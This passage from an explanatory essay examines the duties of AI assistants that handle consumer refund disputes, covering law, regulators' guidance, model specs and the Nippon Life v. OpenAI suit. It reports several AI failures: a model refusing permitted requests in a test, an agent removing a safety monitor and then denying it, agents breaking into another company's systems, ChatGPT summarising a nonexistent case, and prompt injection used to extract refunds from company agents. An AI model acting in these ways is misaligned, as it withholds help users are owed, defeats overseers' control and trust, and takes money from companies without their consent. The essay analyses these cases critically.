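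They don't expect courts to create this duty from existing agency law, because a principal must directly control the agent, and users don't directly control the provider. New legislation or regulation would be necessary. Their proposal covers only tasks that a user has delegated, and would start in sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties. Consumers might therefore gain protection in disputes over hospital bills and bank charges before they gain it in disputes over broken laptops.

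In April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none included a duty of loyalty or care. The terms mostly leave users with the risk of relying on the answers, and paying for a better plan generally doesn't change this. Greenwood regards these terms as ordinary risk management and notes that full liability under agency law might be commercially unworkable. But many companies that sell software to law firms do accept a limited role as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers need that protection for their clients' information. A dispute service could offer consumers similar terms and charge for them.

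Many assistants combine one company's model with another company's app. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. A consumer who loses a claim can't easily tell whether the model or the app was at fault. It would be simplest to let them seek compensation from the company they signed up with, which could then try to recover the money from the model's developer.

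Private lawsuits would still catch few breaches, because someone who loses $20.50 by settling early is unlikely to notice, let alone sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore propose that providers report harmful incidents to the FTC. They also discuss Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was still a discussion draft in August 2026. It would require providers to register with the FTC and would ban agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense.

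### The Loyal Agents project

Consumer Reports and Stanford University are trying to turn these duties into tests that could help people choose an assistant. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans for a neutral rating service and a standard way to give an agent authority that the user can withdraw. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa among the participants in a workshop. These companies bring useful expertise, but some sell models or agents that such a service might rate.

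Greenwood's report for the project describes an early test in which GPT-4o mini, a small model, received a list of duties and spending limits, then answered 40 consumer requests and seven business ones. Another language model judged 33 of the 40 consumer answers acceptable. In the other seven, GPT-4o mini refused something it should have done. When asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, for example, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with particular sellers. An assistant this cautious would leave much of a dispute to the consumer.

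The results provide little evidence about how the model handles conflicts of interest, because only two of the consumer requests tested this. The model passed both, although in one it didn't explicitly disclose links with sellers. A model that gave in to commissions half the time would have a 25% chance of passing both. The test also didn't cover long negotiations or hidden instructions from the other side.

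Organisations that promote loyalty may hesitate to accept a legal duty of loyalty themselves. Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports' user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with its users, though that agreement is not for an AI agent.

### Whether consumer law is enough

British regulators have so far relied mainly on existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses titled *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under this guidance, a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate consumers.

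Much of the guidance concerns company agents, but one example, a service that uses AI to find cheap deals, is closer to a consumer's assistant. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A dispute assistant could apply the same principle by telling the consumer if it considered only negotiation and not a chargeback or the ombudsman.

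The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*, a research paper published with the guidance, warns that agents could steer people towards more profitable products that suit them less, and asks whether current protections are adequate. Ashurst's *Free agent?*, a law firm's summary, lists the safeguards the CMA proposes for a personal shopping and finance agent, including accepting liability for what the agent does, asking the user to confirm high-risk actions and keeping records.

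On November 24, 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. The CMA (2026) says that Meta had made its terms fairer after the two discussed them. Terms should not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong, and users should be able to control easily what an agent can access and do. The CMA also tells consumers they can start with the most limited mode. In a dispute, that could mean letting the assistant research and draft before allowing it to negotiate.

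*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants clear limits on agents. In a joint letter to ministers, the two authorities and the regulators for data protection and communications set out what they expect from providers. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

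There is a good argument that ordinary consumer law is enough in Britain. A provider that hides that a merchant pays it commission already risks breaking the rules against misleading consumers, and a business must carry out a paid service with reasonable care and skill. The CMA can act without waiting for a consumer to sue. A separate duty of loyalty could make assistants more expensive, which would hurt people with small claims most. It could also encourage the needless refusals that Greenwood observed.

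Consumer law may not cover a provider that discloses its conflicts and still gives biased advice. A service could state that it takes 25% of any savings, then keep recommending early settlements. Its customers would know about the fee but not how much more they might have won. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to recommend the better option for the consumer, regardless of what the provider earns. This gap may be wider in the United States, where, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, FTC cases such as the one against DoNotPay have targeted false advertising rather than conflicts of interest.

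Either approach needs evidence that individual consumers don't have. If providers kept a record of each offer, the assistant's recommendation and the fee at stake, a regulator could compare thousands of disputes and check whether the advice changed when the provider stood to earn more.

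## What an assistant owes the company and other people

An assistant can serve its user well and still harm others who never chose the assistant or agreed to its terms. A company may pay a false claim, an employee may spend a morning answering a letter that cites made-up laws, and other customers with complaints may wait longer for an answer.

There are three common positions on what the assistant owes them:

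- **Advocacy:** it may press any lawful point for the consumer, as a lawyer would.
- **Equal honesty:** it must be as honest to the company as it is to the consumer.
- **Conditional duties:** it owes the other side less when that side is a machine or behaves badly.

### Pressing every lawful point

The case for advocacy starts from an imbalance, since the company has the records, the lawyers and often its own AI agent. If the consumer's assistant also made the company's arguments, nobody would be arguing only for the consumer.

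A judge and an opponent check a lawyer's arguments, and a licensing body can end the lawyer's career. An assistant's complaint may go to a first-level employee who has only a few minutes to check it. Lawyers also have limited time, so hardly any would take a $200 claim with a 10% chance of success, while an assistant can pursue one for everyone who asks.

Suppose 10,000 people do ask. Each spends $5, and each complaint costs the company $30 to answer. Consumers receive $200,000 in total, and the two sides spend $350,000 on the process. Every complaint may be lawful, and some of those consumers were owed the money. But the law alone doesn't stop an assistant from generating complaints that cost more to handle than they recover.

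### Being equally honest to both sides

Honesty can mean not making false statements, or it can mean volunteering whatever the other person would want to know. The assistant owes the consumer both. It can't also owe the company both, because it would then have to break the consumer's confidence by revealing that they would settle for $178 in the earlier $300 dispute.

Equal honesty is workable only in the narrower sense that the assistant makes no false statements to anyone, while volunteering harmful facts only to the consumer. Even this standard rules out some useful bluffs, such as telling the company that the consumer will never accept less than $210.

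An assistant known for refusing to make false claims could get its honest users paid faster, because companies would have less reason to investigate their requests. Suppose a company can investigate a $100 refund request for $10. If 5% of requests are false, an investigation saves $5 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company does better to pay at once. If 30% are false, it saves $30, so the company does better to investigate. The company would need a way to confirm which assistant sent a request, though, and a dishonest consumer could switch to another assistant.

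### When the other side is a machine or behaves badly

A customer who gets money by lying to a chatbot takes it from the company, just as if they had lied to an employee. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, even if no human reads them. The *Moffatt* ruling held a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, so it is reasonable to treat what customers tell a chatbot as told to the company.

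Some duties apply only when the assistant is dealing with a person. It can ask a company's AI agent the same question four times without tiring or upsetting anyone, but with a human employee it should be more patient and take up less time.

A company that falsely claims its decision is final has less right to the consumer's patience. The assistant can refuse to extend a deadline, keep a record and go to an ombudsman, but it still can't lie, for example by inventing an internet outage. An assistant usually hears only one side, so it may be wrong about who behaved badly, as Claude apparently was in the cruise passenger's case. The company's agent could make the same mistake about the consumer, so if suspicion justified lying, both might soon be lying to each other.

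### What the written rules require

The American Bar Association's Rule 4.1, a model that US states adapt for their own lawyers, bars a lawyer from knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law" to someone other than the client. The official comment adds that lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side. It also says that, by convention, statements about what settlement a client would accept don't usually count as statements of material fact.

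Under the association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), a lawyer for an employer may bluff by understating what the employer is willing to pay, but may not say that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it will cost $20.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter. Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", including through technically true statements. The constitution makes no exception for negotiations, but Claude may decline to answer a question, so it can keep secret the lowest offer the consumer would accept.

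The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude itself asserts. When Claude drafts a letter for the consumer to sign, the statements are the consumer's, and Claude has to judge whether helping would harm someone. When Claude phones the company itself, it has to make that judgment and also follow the honesty rules, so an assistant that acts for the consumer is under tighter rules than one that only drafts.

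On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attention to professional norms and the circumstances of the people affected.

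An assistant's first duty is to follow human intent faithfully, and OpenAI limits how far a model may substitute its own idea of the public good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that OpenAI doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity "autonomously". They should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because otherwise OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

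Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new text similar in philosophy to the old. The Spec is still a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. Users can override some of the Spec's principles but not the "root-level" ones, which exist partly to prevent violations of the law. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to help with hard cases.

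The documents differ most on bluffing:

| What the assistant does | Rule 4.1 | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a parcel never came, knowing that it did | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, since this would be fraud |
| Says the consumer won't take less than $210, when the minimum is $178 | Usually allowed | Forbidden | Unclear from the five values |
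| Asks for $210 and keeps the minimum secret | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The five values leave it unclear whether the bluff is acceptable, because a model could tell its user the truth about the bluff while misleading the company. Professional norms don't settle this either, since lawyers' norms allow this kind of bluff. The assistant can avoid the problem by asking for $210 and giving its reasons.

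A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A week before revising the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### A parcel that did arrive

Suppose a consumer tells the assistant that a $240 jacket came on time but asks it to report the jacket missing. All three documents rule this out. A separate American Bar Association rule bars lawyers from helping clients commit fraud.

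The assistant should refuse to write the claim and ask why the consumer wants the money back. The shop may accept a return if the jacket doesn't fit, and the consumer may have a valid claim if it is faulty. OpenAI wants its models to warn users about poor choices and then let them decide, but that freedom doesn't extend to taking money from someone else.

A tracking record that shows a delivery is a weaker reason to refuse, because a courier may have left the parcel at the wrong door or a thief may have taken it. If the consumer says it never came, the assistant should mention the record, ask whether a neighbour has the parcel, and then write an accurate claim: "The tracking page shows a delivery on March 14, but I did not receive the parcel."

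If the consumer admits that the claim was false after the assistant has sent it, the assistant should stop pursuing it and urge the consumer to withdraw it. Telling the shop without the consumer's permission would be more drastic. Rule 4.1 requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact when necessary to avoid assisting a client's fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it. An assistant may also have misunderstood an ambiguous message, so refusing further help is usually safer than reporting the consumer.

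### A photo of the damage

A consumer may ask the assistant to improve a photo of a cracked screen. Cropping or brightening the photo can help the company see the crack, but making the crack longer would create false evidence, even if the screen is broken and the company owes a repair. A safe practice is to send the original with any edited version and explain the edit.

There is already at least one well-documented case of a buyer using fake images to claim a refund. WIRED reported in December 2025 that a buyer in China had sent a crab seller two videos of dead crabs to get a refund. The seller, Gao Jing, whose family had farmed crabs for more than 30 years, noticed that the legs pointed the wrong way. The number of male and female crabs also differed between the videos, and one crab had nine legs. Gao went to the police, who found that the videos were fake and detained the buyer for eight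 days.

One case can't show how common such fakes are. Forter, a company that sells fraud detection, told WIRED that the use of AI-doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15% since the start of 2025. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 0.1% of claims to 0.115%, or from 10% to 11.5%. Forter also benefits commercially when merchants worry about fraud.

WIRED found that the problem was worst for goods that sellers don't usually want back, such as fresh food, cheap cosmetics and fragile cups. For these goods, the photo is often the only evidence, because sellers can only inspect items that are returned, and returning something like a box of dead crabs would be impractical.

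Software that detects fake photos also harms some honest customers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photos are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine photos. It flags 45 fakes and about 48 genuine photos, so just over half of the flagged photos come from honest customers. A merchant could reasonably ask for more evidence when a photo is flagged, but rejecting every flagged claim would be unfair.

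Fakes can also come from the company's side. In December 2025 a DoorDash customer in Austin, Texas, reported that a driver had marked an order as delivered and submitted what looked like an AI-generated photo of the food at his front door. DoorDash removed the driver from its service. A consumer's assistant should therefore compare a proof-of-delivery photo with the real doorway, just as a careful merchant would check a customer's photo of damage.

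### "Am I talking to an AI?"

When a company employee sincerely asks whether the assistant is an AI, it should say yes. Anthropic's constitution bars Claude from denying that it is an AI then, and OpenAI's value of honesty and transparency supports the same answer. A false answer could be material under Rule 4.1's standard, since some companies refuse to deal with AI callers.

On the phone, an assistant should say that it is an AI without waiting to be asked. If its voice sounds human, the employee will probably assume that it is a person, and the assistant benefits from the mistake. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An assistant can meet this standard in its first sentence by saying that it is an AI, whom it is calling for and what that person has authorised.

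Disclosing that the caller is an AI can cost the consumer money. In the earlier example of the $60 charge, the expected gain is $30 if the company listens, and each AI call costs $5. If 90% of companies talk to a caller they believe is human but only 30% talk to a declared AI, disclosure reduces the average net value of a call by $18, from $22 to $4.

An assistant that lies about being an AI gives the company good reason to doubt that the customer authorised it. It is better for the customer to join the call briefly to confirm the authorisation. If the company still refuses to deal with the assistant, the assistant can include the refusal in a complaint.

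When a consumer reads, signs and sends a written complaint, it is the consumer's own statement, and most companies don't need to know who helped with the wording. If a company or an ombudsman asks, the consumer should answer truthfully.

### An offer that is too high

A company agent can offer too much in several ways, and the assistant's duty depends on the cause.

Suppose the consumer claims $300 and the company agent offers $350. Companies often add something for the trouble, so the assistant may accept if the consumer has authorised it. If the agent has simply overestimated the consumer's chance of winning, the assistant doesn't have to correct it, just as the company wouldn't correct a consumer who underestimated theirs.

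If the agent offers $3,000, it has almost certainly added a zero. US contract law can let a party out of an agreement it made by mistake if the other side had reason to know about the mistake. The assistant should ask the company to confirm the amount. This also protects the consumer, who might otherwise spend the money and then have to return it.

Lawyers face a similar limit on taking advantage of the other side's mistakes. In a 1986 informal opinion, the American Bar Association advised that a lawyer who notices that the other side has accidentally left an agreed term out of a contract should point out the omission.

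The duty to correct an error is clearest when the assistant caused it. If the assistant gave the wrong purchase date and the company paid a refund because of that date, the assistant has to correct it even if the customer then loses the refund.

### A company agent that is easy to trick

Prompt injection, or giving an AI hidden instructions, will get some company agents to pay, and it also worked on models in Liu's refund-desk tests. An assistant that uses it takes the money without the company's real consent. According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec also warns against getting around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so the assistant couldn't have a second AI agent do it either.

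A useful test is whether the message would still work if a manager read it and understood how it was meant to work. A receipt, a quotation from the company's policy or a threat to go to the ombudsman passes, but a hidden instruction fails. Using the word "dispute" so that a simple chatbot recognises a complaint also passes, because a manager would want the chatbot to recognise it.

Repeated attempts are harder to judge. Priest found that a company agent may respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes. If an undeserving claim has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, 20 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 64%, even if every message is true. Rewording a claim 20 times until the software makes a mistake is close to a trick, but asking for a review because the agent overlooked a document is fair.

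An assistant dealing with a company's software might also suspect that the exchange is a test with no real money at stake. Under the revised Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects. In a refund dispute, the direct effect, the payment, matters at least as much.

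### The same complaint to ten bodies

A consumer who is angry with a bank may want to send the same complaint to ten regulators, ombudsmen and consumer groups. The complaint may be accurate and sending it ten times may be lawful, so rules about honesty hardly apply, provided that the consumer answers truthfully when asked about the other nine.

The objection to filing complaints with ten bodies is the work it creates. If each body spends half an hour finding out whether it can help, the complaints take five hours of staff time. Perhaps one body can order a refund and another collects reports to detect patterns. The other eight can only reply, which keeps other complainants waiting. On a larger scale, this becomes agentic flooding, in which AI agents submit more than institutions can handle.

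Rule 4.4 for lawyers goes further here than Rule 4.1, because it forbids tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone else. OpenAI's value of care, which includes attention to the people affected, could also cover the staff and the people waiting in the queue. The assistant should recommend the two useful bodies and explain why the others won't help. This also saves the consumer from answering ten sets of follow-up questions.

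If the consumer insists, a developer has to choose between respecting that wish and protecting strangers from a small burden. Ten honest letters from one person do little damage, so a warning is probably enough. A provider has much less excuse if its product offers to send every complaint to ten bodies.

### The insurer that sued OpenAI

A company harmed by this kind of help may sue the AI developer. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, over help that ChatGPT gave an opponent. The court has not yet tested the insurer's account.

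Graciela Dela Torre had claimed disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid from 2019 until November 2021, then decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and in January 2024 she gave up all claims related to the policy in return for a settlement payment. The court dismissed the case permanently.

A year later she wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer replied that the settlement prevented this. According to the complaint, she gave his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, arguing that they had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and that she hadn't known some of the terms.

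In February 2025 the judge denied the motion, finding that Dela Torre's "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the case. The insurer says she made 30 more filings in that case and almost 60 in a second lawsuit, all with ChatGPT's help. One cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that doesn't exist. When the insurer's side asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT produced a summary.

The insurer accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to JetStream's *AI Advisory*.

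In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the insurer should blame people who misuse ChatGPT, as Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports. OpenAI told the court that Dela Torre "was entitled to represent herself" and to use ChatGPT as a tool, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. OpenAI added that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

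*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reviewed the arguments while the case was still pending on October 9, 2026. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. The insurer replies that OpenAI itself had the intent, through the way it trained the model, and knew about the chats because it monitors them. The insurer also notes that OpenAI described agents that broke into another company's systems during a test as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

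OpenAI's praise for ChatGPT's legal help is compatible with its claim that ChatGPT merely predicts words, although Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency. A legal handbook also helps people without intending anything. The better objection is that a handbook doesn't read a lawyer's letter and advise the client to distrust it.

The licensing claim may be decided on a technicality. Illinois has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, but the insurer relied on an older one written for unlicensed individuals. If OpenAI wins on that point, the ruling will do little to clarify what a chatbot may do.

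By the insurer's account, ChatGPT failed both Dela Torre and the insurer. A good assistant would have explained that a settlement normally ends a dispute, asked what evidence she had of pressure to sign, and suggested a second lawyer. Such evidence might have justified one motion, but not the dozens more that followed the judge's refusal. She lost time and her lawyers because of them.

Suppose a consumer accepts $190 to settle a $300 claim, then asks the assistant to start a chargeback for the full amount. The assistant should explain that the consumer has given up the claim. It can help with the chargeback if the company never paid the $190 or lied to get the agreement.

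A broad victory for the insurer could make developers refuse legal help to everyone, including people with good claims who can't afford a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, so the effect could be large. If OpenAI won broadly, the opposing party would have to recover its costs from individuals, many of whom couldn't pay. A narrower rule would make a developer liable only if its assistant knew about a binding settlement and urged the user to break it, not if it merely drafted what the user asked for.

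### Who pays for dishonest claims

The company pays first and may pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices. Honest people who claim later can also be harmed, because the company changes how it treats everyone.

The company described earlier can investigate a $100 refund request for $10. If it receives 950 honest requests and 50 false ones each month, it refunds everyone and loses $5,000 to false claims.

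Now suppose AI-made photos raise the number of false requests to 250. The expected saving from an investigation rises to about $21, so the company starts asking customers to return the item for inspection. Returning it takes each honest customer an hour, worth $15 at the earlier rate. Together, the 950 honest customers lose $14,250 worth of time, almost three times what the company used to lose to false requests. If the inspection also wrongly rejects 4% of them, 38 honest customers lose $100 each.

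The company may be slow to drop the inspections even if they work. False requests might fall back to 50, but the company can't tell how many would return if it trusted photos again.

People with the smallest claims are hurt most. Someone owed a $12 refund won't spend $15 worth of time on it, so an honest customer gives up because of other people's fakes. If staff choose whom to inspect, the burden may also fall unevenly, as refusals did in Furth-Matzkin's Chicago study.

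This cost is the best argument against treating a small lie to a large company as harmless, because people the liar never meets pay for part of the $100 the liar gains.

An assistant's provider can detect some dishonesty that a single company can't. If a user reports 12 missing parcels from 12 shops in a year, each shop sees one ordinary complaint, but the assistant may have written all 12. That number alone doesn't prove fraud, since the user may live in a building where parcels often disappear. The provider could ask for more detail before helping with a thirteenth complaint, and refuse if the answers contradict the user's own records. Sharing a list of suspicious users with shops would catch more liars, but it would break the confidentiality that honest users depend on, and people listed by mistake might never learn why their refunds are delayed.
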